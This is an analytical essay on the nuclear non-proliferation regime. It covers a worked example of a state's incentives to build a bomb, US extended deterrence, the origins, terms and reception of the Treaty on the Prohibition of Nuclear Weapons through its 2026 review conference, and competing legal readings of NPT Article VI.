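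Macdonald raised this problem in 2017. The model has two superpowers, and she asked what would happen if the United States became unwilling or unable to enforce the treaty, and whether China would want to help. The evidence so far is discouraging. Russia and China repeatedly voted for Security Council sanctions on North Korea between 2006 and 2017. In May 2022 they vetoed new ones, and in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the old ones. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that great-power rivalry is eroding the whole system, and calls for practical co-operation among the United States, Russia and China to repair it.

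### A worked example

A simple calculation with invented numbers helps to separate the reasons for restraint, though the method is much cruder than Coe and Vaynman's. Suppose a government is deciding whether to build a bomb. It values the weapon at 10 and expects the programme to cost 4. It also expects penalties worth 5, such as sanctions, the loss of reactor fuel or an air strike on its plants. It thinks there is a 0.6 chance that a rival would build a bomb in response, which would reduce its security by 8, so the expected loss is 0.6 × 8 = 4.8.

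Net value = 10 − 4 − 5 − 4.8 = −3.8

Defenders of the division argue that a non-nuclear government can decide against building nuclear weapons for reasons that don't depend on whether the five nuclear-weapon states keep their promises. The government may deeply resent their broken promises and still reach the same decision.

Now suppose that other non-nuclear states are so resentful that they stop helping to enforce the treaty. They keep trading with the offender and vote against sanctions, so the expected penalties fall from 5 to 1. The net value of building a weapon rises to +0.2, and the government builds one. With these numbers, it would build whenever the expected penalties were below 1.2.

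The rival's likely behaviour can change as well. The whole expected loss results from the government's decision only if the rival would otherwise never build. If the government thinks the rival has a 0.4 chance of getting a bomb anyway, the government's programme adds only 0.2 to the risk, and the expected loss falls to 0.2 × 8 = 1.6.

| Case | Value | Cost | Penalties | Expected loss from rival | Net |
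|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival builds only in response, penalties hold | 10 | 4 | 5 | 4.8 | −3.8 |
| Rival builds only in response, penalties fall | 10 | 4 | 1 | 4.8 | +0.2 |
| Rival may build anyway, penalties hold | 10 | 4 | 5 | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| Rival may build anyway, penalties fall | 10 | 4 | 1 | 1.6 | +3.4 |

While penalties hold, doubt about a rival brings a government close to building a bomb, and weak enforcement then leads it to build one. Defenders of the division therefore worry a great deal about inspections in the Middle East. In 2018 the Saudi crown prince said that if Iran developed a bomb, his country would do the same as soon as possible. Brookings' *Will Putin's invasion spur nuclear proliferation*, written some years before the war of 2026, predicted that an unconstrained Iran would put pressure on Saudi Arabia first. AP reported in May 2026 that Iran had not let inspectors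 into the sites that American aircraft bombed in June 2025, so Saudi Arabia has less information about Iran's program than it did.

Penalties also depend on which state is pursuing the bomb. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its enrichment programme, but needed Pakistan's help after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. Brands quotes Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, as saying of the American objection, "we will now set that aside for the time being". Pakistan had never joined the NPT, but a member with a useful location could infer that it too might escape penalties.

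This calculation leaves out a lot. It assumes that a government has a single, settled view of its interests, but generals, scientists and finance ministers may all want different things. South Africa gave up its weapons largely for domestic reasons, according to the Carnegie Endowment's 2010 account. The calculation also leaves out the years a weapons programme takes, during which the state bears the penalties and the risk of attack without yet having a weapon to deter one.

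Disarmament can also indirectly affect whether a state sees a bomb as worth having. A government that fears a nuclear power will value a bomb of its own more highly, and might value it less if that power disarmed. Colombia's representative told the 2000 review conference that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons would truly guarantee non-nuclear states against nuclear attack. The Carnegie Endowment notes that Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine agreed to join the treaty while the United States and Russia were cutting their arsenals, and suggests that those cuts created norms that influenced South Africa, Argentina and Brazil. But that was a single favourable period in which much else was changing, and Scheinman finds the wider record on whether disarmament slows proliferation "largely inconclusive".

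Most members would clearly lose by building a bomb. Malaysia, for example, might value one at 2, which is less than the programme would cost even without a penalty. The treaty's defenders therefore have good reason to expect such states to stay. The uncertain cases are states with both the industry to build a bomb and an enemy to deter, and many of these are American allies.

### Extended deterrence

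Under extended deterrence, the United States promises to use nuclear weapons if necessary to defend an ally. The promise covers the 29 NATO members that have no nuclear weapons, as well as Japan, South Korea and Australia. Article II binds these 32 governments just as it binds Egypt or Indonesia, but they get part of the benefit of a bomb without building one.

In the worked example, an American guarantee might lower the value of a national bomb from 10 to 6. Even if penalties fell to 1, the net value would be 6 − 4 − 1 − 4.8 = −3.8, the same as when enforcement was strong. An ally that trusts the guarantee has little reason to build a bomb, whatever happens to the rest of the regime. American planners understood this. A 1992 planning document, quoted in the journal American Affairs, warned that unchecked proliferation "could tempt Germany, Japan, and other industrial powers" to acquire nuclear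 weapons. Taiwan and South Korea had already stopped weapons work during the Cold War after the United States secretly pressured them and renewed its security guarantees.

The guarantee also gives these governments a reason to oppose rapid disarmament. Japan is the clearest example. It is the only country to have suffered nuclear attack, and every year since 1994 it has sponsored a United Nations resolution calling for the elimination of nuclear weapons. But it relies on American warheads to deter nuclear-armed China, North Korea and Russia. If the United States disarmed quickly and the others did not, Japan would have to choose between living with the threat and building its own bomb. Even small changes worry the allies. In 2021 several urged President Biden not to declare that the United States would never use nuclear weapons first, because they wanted an adversary to fear a nuclear reply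 to a conventional invasion. NATO's 2022 Strategic Concept states that the alliance will remain nuclear for as long as nuclear weapons exist.

The non-nuclear states are therefore divided on disarmament. South Africa accuses the five nuclear-weapon states of breaking their promise to disarm, but Poland would be alarmed if the United States disarmed before Russia. Poland's position is not typical, since more than 150 non-nuclear members have no American security guarantee. Extended deterrence gives those members a reason to accept the arsenals only if they believe that it keeps Japan and Germany from building bombs.

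The guarantee also depends on the allies' belief in it. Brands doubts that the nuclear promise alone restrained West Germany and South Korea, because American troops were stationed in both countries and may have mattered as much. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea said his country might build its own weapons if the North Korean threat grew. That April Washington offered Seoul regular consultations on nuclear planning, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT. Bell and his co-authors (2023) expect more episodes like this. They argue that the conditions that made American non-proliferation policy effective are all weakening, and that the United States will have to "pay more" for the deals it can still make.

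### Why members may stay but not help

Critics can accept nearly all of this and still object that self-interest gives Indonesia a reason to stay in the treaty, where it gives up almost nothing by being a member, but much less reason to help enforce the rules. If the Security Council imposes sanctions on Iran, every state that fears an Iranian bomb benefits, whether or not it gave up Iranian oil or used its diplomatic influence on the vote. A government that considers only its own interests will leave enforcement to others, and one that also resents the nuclear powers will feel more justified in doing so. The Carnegie Endowment made this distinction in its account of the 2000 conference, judging that most countries were not about to build nuclear weapons out of frustration with American hypocrisy, but that American security required the support of many nations.

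That support matters because a Security Council resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes. The five permanent members, which are also the five nuclear-weapon states, therefore need at least four elected members to vote with them. In June 2010 the Council adopted its heaviest sanctions yet on Iran by twelve votes, with Brazil and Turkey voting against and Lebanon abstaining. Resentment was not the only motive, since Brazil and Turkey had just negotiated a fuel-exchange deal with Iran and wanted to save it. Turkey also has American nuclear bombs on its soil. Still, both countries preferred their own diplomacy to a penalty that the treaty's defenders considered essential.

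Coe and Vaynman's model contains a possible answer. In it, the superpowers expect most other states only to comply, and take on the burden of enforcement themselves. On that view, Brazil's vote mattered little in 2010 because all five permanent members of the Security Council, including Russia and China, supported the sanctions and the resolution passed. The answer fails for North Korea, which left the treaty and built the bomb, because Russia and China have used their vetoes to protect it. Washington can still impose its own sanctions, but it needs Indonesian banks and Malaysian ports to apply them, and the security argument cannot guarantee that those countries' governments will help.

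A European Leadership Network commentary argues that if members stay in the treaty because restraint suits them, pressing the five nuclear powers to disarm will not bring it down. It adds that constant warnings of collapse have encouraged members to protect the status quo when they could be demanding progress.

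## The case for banning nuclear weapons without the nuclear powers

In the 2010s a group of non-nuclear states set out to ban nuclear weapons without the five nuclear powers. They could not do so at a review conference, where any party can block a text. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, a standing body of 65 states, also works by consensus and has negotiated no treaty since the test ban of 1996. The United Nations General Assembly decides by vote, and states without nuclear weapons have a large majority there. In 2017 they used that majority to produce the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which bans the weapons for every member. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined.

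### From a phrase in 2010 to a vote in 2017

At the 2010 review conference, the parties agreed by consensus on a final document that expressed deep concern at the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any use of nuclear weapons. Switzerland was among the states that got this new phrase included. A few weeks earlier, Jakob Kellenberger, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, had told diplomats in Geneva that nobody could adequately help the survivors of a nuclear attack. The five nuclear powers accepted the phrase, probably because it committed them to nothing. But it gave Austria and Mexico a new subject to raise. They had little say over how many warheads Russia and the United States needed for their security, but they had as much right as anyone to ask what an explosion would do to hospitals and crops.

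Norway, a NATO member, held the first conference on that question in Oslo in March 2013, and 127 states attended. Mexico followed in Nayarit in February 2014 with 146 states, and Austria in Vienna that December with 158. Doctors, physicists and relief agencies presented evidence on burns, radiation, accidents and near-misses. Speakers described research suggesting that a war between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs could put more than a billion people at risk of famine. The Norwegian chair concluded that no state or international body was likely to cope with the immediate emergency after a nuclear detonation. The five nuclear powers jointly boycotted the Oslo conference, but the United States and Britain attended the one in Vienna. India and Pakistan went to all three.

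At the end of the Vienna conference, Austria promised to work to "fill the legal gap", meaning that treaties banned biological and chemical weapons but not nuclear ones. Other governments joined the promise, which became known as the Humanitarian Pledge. It had 107 supporters by the end of the failed 2015 review conference and later had 127.

The supporters then took the matter to the General Assembly, which set up a working group, open to all UN members, that met in Geneva in 2016. The nuclear-armed states stayed away and left allies such as Australia, Germany and Japan to argue against a ban. The group's report recommended negotiations in 2017. Many delegates expected to adopt it by consensus, but Australia asked for a vote, and the report passed by 68 to 22, with 13 abstentions. The United States sent its NATO allies a paper urging them to vote against the negotiations in the General Assembly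 rather than abstain, and to stay away if the talks went ahead. In December 2016 the Assembly approved the negotiations by 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions.

The negotiators met in New York from 27 to 31 March and from 15 June to 7 July 2017, under Elayne Whyte Gómez of Costa Rica. They worked under the Assembly's rules, so a two-thirds majority could adopt the text. The Netherlands, whose parliament had pressed the government to take part, was the only NATO member to do so. On 7 July it cast the only vote against the treaty, while Singapore abstained and 122 states voted in favour. That count overstates support for the treaty, because about 70 UN members, including all nine nuclear-armed states, took no part, and some of the 122 have never signed, among them Egypt, Iran, Saudi Arabia, Sweden and Switzerland.

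That autumn the Nobel Peace Prize went to the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of campaign groups that had lobbied for the treaty throughout.

### What the treaty requires

Under Article 1 of the *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (TPNW), reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book (2026), each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, test, produce, acquire, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons, to transfer or accept them, or to use or threaten to use them. A party also may not help, encourage or induce anyone else to do any of this, or let another state station nuclear weapons on its territory. The NPT has no explicit rule about threats or stationing, so the TPNW settles the dispute over American bombs in Germany and Italy, at least for states that join it.

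The ban on assistance is the vaguest of these duties. When Cuba ratified the treaty, it attached a statement interpreting this ban to cover the transit of nuclear weapons through a party's territory and the financing of any prohibited activity, and the ban on testing to cover computer simulation. The statement appears in the United Nations' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, the official record of signatures. The treaty itself does not mention transit, financing or computer simulation, and not all other parties have adopted Cuba's interpretation.

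Article 4 lets a nuclear-armed state join in two ways. It can destroy its weapons before joining, and must then let an international authority verify that it has ended its programme irreversibly. Or it can join first and destroy them afterwards. If France did this, it would have to take its warheads off operational status immediately, submit a plan within 60 days for destroying them, and negotiate that plan with the same authority, which the parties have not yet designated. The parties' first meeting, in Vienna in June 2022, set a limit of ten years for destruction, with a possible extension of up to five. A state that hosts another country's weapons, as Belgium does, would have 90 days to have them removed.

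Under Article 3, a party without nuclear weapons must keep at least the safeguards it had when the treaty came into force, and must conclude a full safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency if it did not have one. A former nuclear-armed state must accept a stricter agreement that gives credible assurance both that it is not diverting declared nuclear material and that it has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

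The ban treaty's duties to victims have no parallel in the NPT. Article 6 requires each party to provide medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support to people under its jurisdiction harmed by nuclear use or testing, and to clean up contaminated land. Article 7 asks other parties to help, and gives those that have used or tested nuclear weapons a particular responsibility. The states that carried out the tests have not joined, so the main burden falls on the countries where the tests took place. Kazakhstan, for example, must care for people harmed by Soviet explosions. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) interviews Karina Lester, a member of an Aboriginal people in South Australia, whose father lost his sight after a British test there in 1953. Neither Australia nor Britain has joined, so neither owes her family anything under the treaty.

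A state must give twelve months' notice to leave the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, compared with three months for the NPT. If the state is at war when the notice period ends, it remains bound by the ban until the war ends.

### How a ban without the nuclear powers is supposed to work

Supporters of a ban think it could put pressure on the nuclear powers even if they do not sign, and they base this on earlier bans. Groups of states negotiated treaties banning anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, outside the forums that require consensus. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. Even so, the trade in mines almost ceased, many manufacturers stopped making them, and even some governments outside the treaty became reluctant to be seen using them. A legal ban on nuclear weapons might similarly lead banks to withdraw funding, parliaments to question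 the weapons, and allies to refuse a role in nuclear planning, until possessing them became an embarrassment.

The comparison has two weaknesses. An army can replace landmines with other weapons, but Pakistan has no substitute for its warheads. The older bans have also weakened when states felt threatened. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia. If a state gives up a ban on mines when it feels endangered, a state that depends on nuclear weapons is unlikely to accept a ban on those.

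The other part of the case holds even if no government changes its mind. If an explosion would harm people far from the war, the states where those people live have a claim to set rules, whether or not the owners of the weapons agree. The parties developed this argument at their third meeting in March 2025. Their declaration, according to MeteoWeb's *La riunione del TPNW respinge le armi* (2025), describes deterrence as resting on a nuclear risk that threatens everyone's survival. The argument applies to Mexico and Kiribati whether or not Japan would build a bomb if it lost American protection, a question the declaration does not address.

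### Backlash or a way of carrying out Article VI

Opponents of the TPNW, and some scholars sympathetic to it, describe it as a backlash against the NPT's two classes of states. Its supporters say they were following Article VI, which requires every party to pursue negotiations on disarmament.

The timing partly supports the first description. Austria made the pledge alone in December 2014, and more than a hundred governments had signed it by the end of a review conference in which the five nuclear powers offered them very little. But the initiative began in 2010, at a successful conference, and a NATO member organised the first meeting, so anger seems to have enlarged a movement that already existed.

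The ban treaty's wording fits the second description better, because states that wanted to bring down the NPT would be unlikely to write it this way. Article 1 copies the words "to any recipient whatsoever" from the NPT, the preamble calls the NPT the cornerstone of disarmament and non-proliferation, and Article 3 forbids parties to reduce their safeguards.

The TPNW's membership is also hard to explain by resentment alone. Egypt and Iran have complained as bitterly as anyone about the NPT, but neither has signed the TPNW. Egypt's main grievance is Israel's arsenal, which the TPNW does not restrict unless Israel joins. Of the six members of the New Agenda Coalition, which presses the nuclear powers to disarm, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa are parties. Brazil signed on the first day, 20 September 2017, but has not ratified. The most common kind of member is a state in Latin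 America, Africa, South-East Asia or the Pacific that had already joined a regional nuclear-weapon-free zone and so gave up almost nothing by joining the TPNW.

The claim that the TPNW's parties have fulfilled Article VI is open to question, because they gave up little by joining and have no warheads for the treaty to remove. Supporters answer that Article VI binds Mexico as well as the United States, and that Mexico cannot negotiate away weapons it does not have. About all it can do is ban them and leave terms on which the nuclear powers can join later. That is a fair account of Mexico's own duty, but the ban does not fulfil anyone else's. "Backlash" accurately describes the mood of 2015 but is misleading about the result, since no state has left the NPT for the TPNW or dropped its safeguards.

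### Objections and replies

In a joint statement on the day of the vote, the United States, Britain and France said they did not intend ever to join the treaty. In 2018 all five nuclear-weapon states declared that they would not sign. In October 2020, when the treaty was close to the 50 ratifications it needed, the United States wrote to governments that had ratified it, telling them they had made "a strategic error" and should withdraw, AP reported, but none did.

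The technical complaint is that the treaty has no rules for verifying disarmament. It does not specify who would count France's warheads, how inspectors could confirm that an object was a warhead without learning its design, or what would happen if they found a hidden one. Defenders answer that the states with the relevant knowledge refused to attend the negotiations, that Article VI of the NPT has no verification rules either, and that an authority can work out the details with the first nuclear-armed state that wants to join. Leaving the details until then is reasonable as long as no such state exists, but any real plan to eliminate an arsenal would need the rules first, because France would not destroy its last warhead without confidence that Russia had done the same.

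Checks on the existing parties are also limited. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors their nuclear material, and outside observers do most of the other monitoring. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor (2026), published by the charity Norwegian People's Aid, classes each party and signatory as compliant or non-compliant. Austria's foreign ministry, one of the treaty's chief promoters, helps fund it.

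Critics also complain that the TPNW does not require the Additional Protocol, so a new party without it can stay at the older safeguards standard. But the NPT does not require the protocol either, and the TPNW, unlike the NPT, bars parties that had accepted it before 2021 from dropping it. The critics are right that the negotiators missed a chance to raise the standard, but they have not shown that any state's standard has fallen.

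A broader charge is that the TPNW damages the NPT. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary, *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, reports opponents' view that the ban is divisive, could undermine the older treaty and may deepen existing splits. Some opponents think Article 18 of the ban places it above the NPT, because it leaves a party's other agreements unaffected only where they are "consistent with" the ban. But the NPT requires non-nuclear states to forgo the bomb and accept safeguards, and both obligations are consistent with the ban, so the clause has little effect on it. States at the TPNW's own review conference again affirmed that the two treaties complement each other, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. Viet Nam's speaker, Do Hung Viet, had presided over the failed NPT conference a few months earlier.

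The record also does not support the charge that the ban weakens the NPT. NPT review conferences failed in 2005 and 2015, before the ban existed, and Russia alone blocked the outcome document in 2022. The ban has added one dispute, over whether an outcome document should mention it. Governments may put their diplomatic effort into the TPNW and expect less of the NPT, but South Africa and Ireland have worked equally hard on both.

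The objection that the pressure falls mainly on democracies is harder to answer. Campaigners can lobby members of parliament in Madrid, publish polls in Tokyo and picket a bank in Amsterdam, but they can do none of this in Pyongyang and very little in Moscow or Beijing. If the pressure worked, Germany might send American bombs home while Russia kept every warhead, and NATO would have made a concession and received nothing in return. Supporters reply that Kazakhstan, a military ally of Russia, has joined, and that in June 2022 the treaty's parties condemned all nuclear threats, explicit or implicit. Their declaration did not name Russia, which had been making such threats since it invaded Ukraine four months before. Kazakhstan gave up little by joining, since it hosted no Russian nuclear weapons, and Russian forces still test missiles at a range on its territory. The objection is correct about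 how the pressure works, though it would matter less if governments had responded to that pressure more often.

The nuclear powers also say that disarmament needs a calmer world. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said on 30 November 2026 that he "firmly rejects" the idea that tension justifies delay, and argued that tension makes elimination more urgent (Africanews, *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament*, 2026). He is right that the risk rises in a crisis. But governments are also least willing to give up weapons then, so his argument gives a reason to want disarmament without making it more likely.

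### What has changed since 2021

The nuclear ban treaty came into force on 22 January 2021. By March 2025 it had 94 signatories and 73 parties, according to the United Nations' record. On 26 September 2025 Ghana ratified it and Kyrgyzstan signed, bringing the number of states that had signed or joined to 99, just over half the world's countries (Arms Control Association, *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold*, 2025). Tonga then joined (The Simons Foundation, *100 states have now signed, ratified, or acceded to the Treaty*), and Gabon signed in September 2026. When the treaty's first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, 75 states were parties and another 26 had signed (allAfrica, *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'*, 2026, republished from UN News).

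The ban treaty's growth has slowed. It had 52 parties on the day it came into force, and sixteen more joined by the end of 2022, but only seven have joined in the four years since. More states support the treaty than have joined it. In September 2023 the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* counted 139 of 197 states as supporters and 43 as opponents, judging those outside the treaty by their most recent General Assembly votes. Forty-two of the supporters had neither signed nor joined. Switzerland's parliament had told its government to sign, but the government still had not.

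#### Allied governments

The ban was most likely to influence American allies, but no NATO member has joined, and neither have Japan, South Korea or Australia. The Philippines, which has a defence treaty with the United States, ratified in February 2021, but it does not take part in nuclear planning. Germany, Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands sent observers to the first meeting in 2022. By late 2026, Democracy Now! listed the NATO countries, Japan, South Korea and Australia among those absent from the review conference.

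Spain came closest to joining. According to Infobae's *El Congreso vota mañana la propuesta de Sumar* (2026), Pedro Sánchez promised in 2018 that Spain would join, while he was seeking left-wing votes to become prime minister. In February 2026 he told the Munich Security Conference that deterrence was a dangerous gamble that demanded zero errors. On 22 September the foreign affairs committee of the Spanish parliament voted on a non-binding motion from Sumar, the junior partner in his coalition, asking the government to start the process of joining. In *Will Spain vote to join the TPNW*, published before the vote, ICAN expected the government to support the motion. Sánchez's Socialists instead abstained, as did the Catalan party Junts. The conservative People's Party and the far-right Vox voted against the motion, and it was defeated.

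The Socialists said they shared the goal but wanted to move in step with Spain's NATO allies, according to Público's *La abstención del PSOE impide que el Congreso apruebe la propuesta* (2026). Carlos Umaña, who directs a Spanish disarmament alliance, says in Infobae's *Carlos Umaña, director de la Alianza por el Desarme Nuclear* (2026) that no law stops NATO members from signing. He is right that the North Atlantic Treaty does not mention nuclear weapons, and Spain has barred them from its territory since its 1986 referendum on NATO membership. But a Spanish government that signed would have to stop endorsing NATO's nuclear strategy, which would be a political break even if it was lawful. The vote suggests that a leader who dislikes deterrence will still not act on that view without allies.

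#### Public opinion

ICAN's polls show large majorities for joining the ban treaty, including 80 per cent of Spaniards in May 2026. But ICAN pays for these polls and has an interest in the results, and a yes-or-no question leaves out the drawbacks of joining. Academic surveys are a better test. Jonathon Baron, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog (2020) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,333 people in Japan. About 75 per cent wanted Japan to join, 17.7 per cent were against and 7.3 per cent were undecided. As an experiment, some respondents read policy arguments against joining or messages that put social pressure on them, while others read neither. Both kinds of message lowered support slightly, but none of them brought it below half.

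Michal Onderco and colleagues (2021) offered Dutch respondents more answers than yes and no, and found opinion less settled. The most popular choice was to join the ban only if the nuclear-armed states or other NATO allies joined too, and few wanted to go ahead regardless. That is close to the Spanish Socialists' position. The Japanese experiment tested whether arguments could turn people against the ban, but not whether they would vote on the issue or accept a weaker alliance. Together, the two studies suggest that support is broad and fairly resistant to official criticism but depends on other countries joining, which may be why governments can ignore it.

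#### Investors

Some investors have cited the change in norms. ABP, the pension fund for Dutch public employees and one of Europe's largest, announced in January 2018 that it would sell its shares in nuclear weapons producers because changes in society, including at international level, had made them unsuitable. Norway's state fund had begun to exclude such companies in 2006, long before the treaty, so the ban strengthened a practice that already existed. ICAN and the Dutch peace group PAX counted 338 institutions financing the main producers in their 2021 report and 287 in the one published early in 2024. But the total financing they counted rose over the same period from about $685 billion to more than $800 billion, as defence shares gained value and the remaining lenders lent more. Since the invasion of Ukraine, several European funds have also loosened their limits on arms companies.

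#### The first review conference

More than 12,000 warheads remain, and the president of the General Assembly told the review conference that he expected the total to grow. South Africa's ambassador, Xolisa Mabhongo, presided over the meeting, which was due to run until 4 December 2026 and produce a plan for the next five years. ICAN's *TPNW First Review Conference* says the main item was progress on the Vienna Action Plan, which the parties adopted in 2022. The plan's 50 actions, which the Japanese campaigner Akira Kawasaki describes in *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます* (2026), cover recruiting members, helping victims and working out how to verify the destruction of an arsenal if a nuclear-armed state ever joins.

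The most practical proposal was an international trust fund for victims and clean-up. Qazinform's *Kazakhstan reaffirms nuclear disarmament commitment at first TPNW review conference* reports that Kazakhstan and Kiribati are promoting it. The Soviet Union tested nuclear bombs in Kazakhstan, and Britain and the United States exploded them over what is now Kiribati. Delegates had a draft outline of the fund before the conference began. They could create it without the consent of Russia, Britain or the United States, but without those countries' money it would depend on states that have never tested a bomb.

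## What Article VI legally requires

Supporters of the ban treaty say they are carrying out Article VI, and the five nuclear-weapon states say they already comply with it. The wording allows both claims because it requires every party to pursue negotiations on ending the arms race, on nuclear disarmament and on general disarmament, but the treaty does not define "good faith", "effective measures" or "an early date".

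Ford (2007), in *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, gives the fullest argument for a narrow reading, under which a state complies if it sincerely tries to negotiate, whatever the result. He was then the American government's special representative for nuclear non-proliferation, though he wrote in his own name. The International Court of Justice took a broader view in 1996, agreeing unanimously that states must also bring the negotiations to a conclusion. Daniel Joyner, a law professor at the University of Alabama, argues on different grounds that the five nuclear-weapon states are in breach.

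### The duty to pursue negotiations

Ford's argument starts from the verb "pursue" in Article VI. The drafters used firm language where they wanted a firm result, as in Article III, which requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. He thinks "pursue" allows for talks that fail or never begin, because a government may try honestly and find no willing partner. In *Ford Responds to David Lowry* (2010), he added that the article does not strictly require negotiations, only the pursuit of them.

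Roscini (2015), in *On Certain Legal Issues Arising from Article VI*, agrees that the article contains no duty to reach an agreement, but he thinks "pursue" requires more than Ford thinks it does. He relies on earlier cases about promises to negotiate. In 1931 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, told Lithuania and Poland that they had not only to enter into negotiations but also to "pursue them as far as possible", which is a heavier duty. In 1969 the International Court of Justice held that negotiations are not meaningful when one side insists on its own position and will not contemplate changing it. In 1957 the tribunal in the Lake Lanoux dispute between France and Spain listed signs of a breach, including abnormal delays, breaking off talks without justification and systematically refusing to consider the other side's proposals.

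Ford's point about unwilling partners still holds under these cases. If the United States makes China a serious offer of talks and China declines, the United States has met its obligation under the article. But China's refusal would then count against it under the Lanoux tests, so when no negotiations take place, it matters which state refused them.

The five nuclear-weapon states' boycott of the 2017 ban negotiations shows how hard that question can be. The boycott looks like a refusal to consider other states' proposals. Britain and France would answer that Article VI does not bind them to any particular forum, and that they favour gradual disarmament. A court would have to judge whether they were pursuing gradual disarmament or only talking about it. It could not infer bad faith from the lack of a result, because the International Court of Justice ruled out that inference in 2011, in a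 case between Macedonia and Greece. Judges also presume good faith unless the complaining state shows otherwise, and as Ford observes, no government would admit to negotiating in bad faith.

### Effective measures and the missing deadline

The article gives no examples of an effective measure. Lawyers on both sides accept that a state can take one alone, by cutting its own arsenal, but they disagree about measures that only limit weapons. Joyner argues that "disarmament" means elimination, so a treaty that caps warheads without aiming at zero does not count. Roscini would count such a treaty if it were a first step in a sincere process towards elimination, but not if the nuclear powers used it to postpone elimination indefinitely. Roscini's view seems better, since arsenals are unlikely to disappear in one step, but it means that whether a treaty counts depends on its signatories' intentions.

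The nuclear powers usually avoid saying what Article VI requires. Hayashi (2020), in *Non-Proliferation Treaty and Nuclear Disarmament*, compares their statements at NPT meetings and finds that British and French speakers typically affirm their commitment to the article and list reductions, but do not define the obligation. Joyner calls this a "rhetorical template" and says China does not follow it.

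Ford admits that his reading has an awkward consequence. A state complies if it sincerely seeks talks during a spiralling arms race, but may technically not comply if it ends the race without talks. He suggests in response that once the race is over, the parties have nothing left to negotiate on that subject.

Ford and Roscini agree that "at an early date" in Article VI applies only to ending the arms race, which it follows in the sentence, so the article sets no deadline for nuclear disarmament. The nuclear powers infer that they may choose the pace as international conditions allow. Their critics can point to the Lanoux award, under which an abnormal delay breaches a duty to negotiate. This is a strong reply, because the duty exists even without a deadline and the treaty came into force in 1970. But nobody has established how long a normal delay would be for a negotiation without precedent.

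Even the clause with a time limit, on ending the arms race, may no longer apply. *The Origin and Interpretation of Article VI* (2008), a reply to Ford, argues that the arms race was over by 1991, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed their Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty. But Ford thinks a duty to end arms races includes a duty to prevent new ones. He used this argument against Iran and North Korea, and wrote that China's build-up presented serious problems under Article VI. His argument would apply equally to the United States and Russia if they began enlarging their arsenals again.

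### General disarmament and the duty on every party

General disarmament would also cover conventional forces. Ford links it to nuclear disarmament through the treaty's preamble, which describes eliminating nuclear weapons "pursuant to a Treaty on general and complete disarmament". He infers that the nuclear powers need not eliminate their nuclear weapons before everyone else disarms too. The preamble also refers to easing international tension to make disarmament possible, which Ford takes to mean that the rest of the world must help create the conditions for disarmament.

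If he is right, France could lawfully keep its warheads until countries such as Egypt and Brazil had given up their armies. Roscini rejects that sequence, and the text supports him. Article VI lists nuclear disarmament and general disarmament as separate subjects of negotiation and doesn't require either to come first. Some lawyers doubt that the clause on general disarmament is binding at all, and Joyner reads it as referring only to nuclear weapons.

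The duty falls on "each of the Parties", so Ford replies to the critics that if the United States is in breach, most non-nuclear-weapon states must be too, because few of them have made any effort to negotiate general disarmament. He also thinks Article VI obliges them to act firmly against proliferators, since a new nuclear-armed state could start a new arms race. Sagan, an American political scientist, proposes that they have a more specific duty to negotiate international control of uranium enrichment and the other processes that can yield material for a bomb.

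Ford has a fair point about general disarmament, which governments have largely stopped discussing, but he is less convincing on nuclear disarmament. Non-nuclear-weapon states have no warheads to offer, and Roscini notes that it makes little sense for them to negotiate without the states that have them. Malaysia's neglect would not release the United States either, because nothing in Article VI makes one party's duty depend on another's performance.

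### The 1996 advisory opinion

The International Court of Justice came to Article VI indirectly. In December 1994 the United Nations General Assembly asked it whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the judges found by eleven votes to three that the law contained no comprehensive ban on using the weapons. Their main conclusion was that use would generally violate the law of war, but that the Court could not decide whether it would be unlawful for a state whose survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this conclusion, and the president carried it with his casting vote.

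The Court then turned to Article VI, which the Assembly had not mentioned. It reasoned that continuing disagreement over the legality of such deadly weapons would damage international law, and that complete nuclear disarmament was the best way to end that disagreement. It described the obligation in the article as one "to achieve a precise result" and as a "twofold obligation to pursue and to conclude negotiations". In the final paragraph, all fourteen judges, including one from each of the five nuclear-weapon states, agreed that there is a duty to conclude negotiations leading to nuclear disarmament.

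Ford objects that the Court answered a question nobody had asked. Lawyers in the English and American tradition call such a passage a dictum and give it little weight. The American judge, Stephen Schwebel, called it that in his dissenting opinion, although he had voted for the paragraph. Ford also thinks the Court's reading makes no sense because a single state cannot conclude a treaty by itself. He cites the American negotiator Gerard Smith, who said that the article "does not require us to achieve any disarmament agreement". Smith was explaining his own government's position, but the drafting record supports him, since the superpowers had refused proposals to name specific measures.

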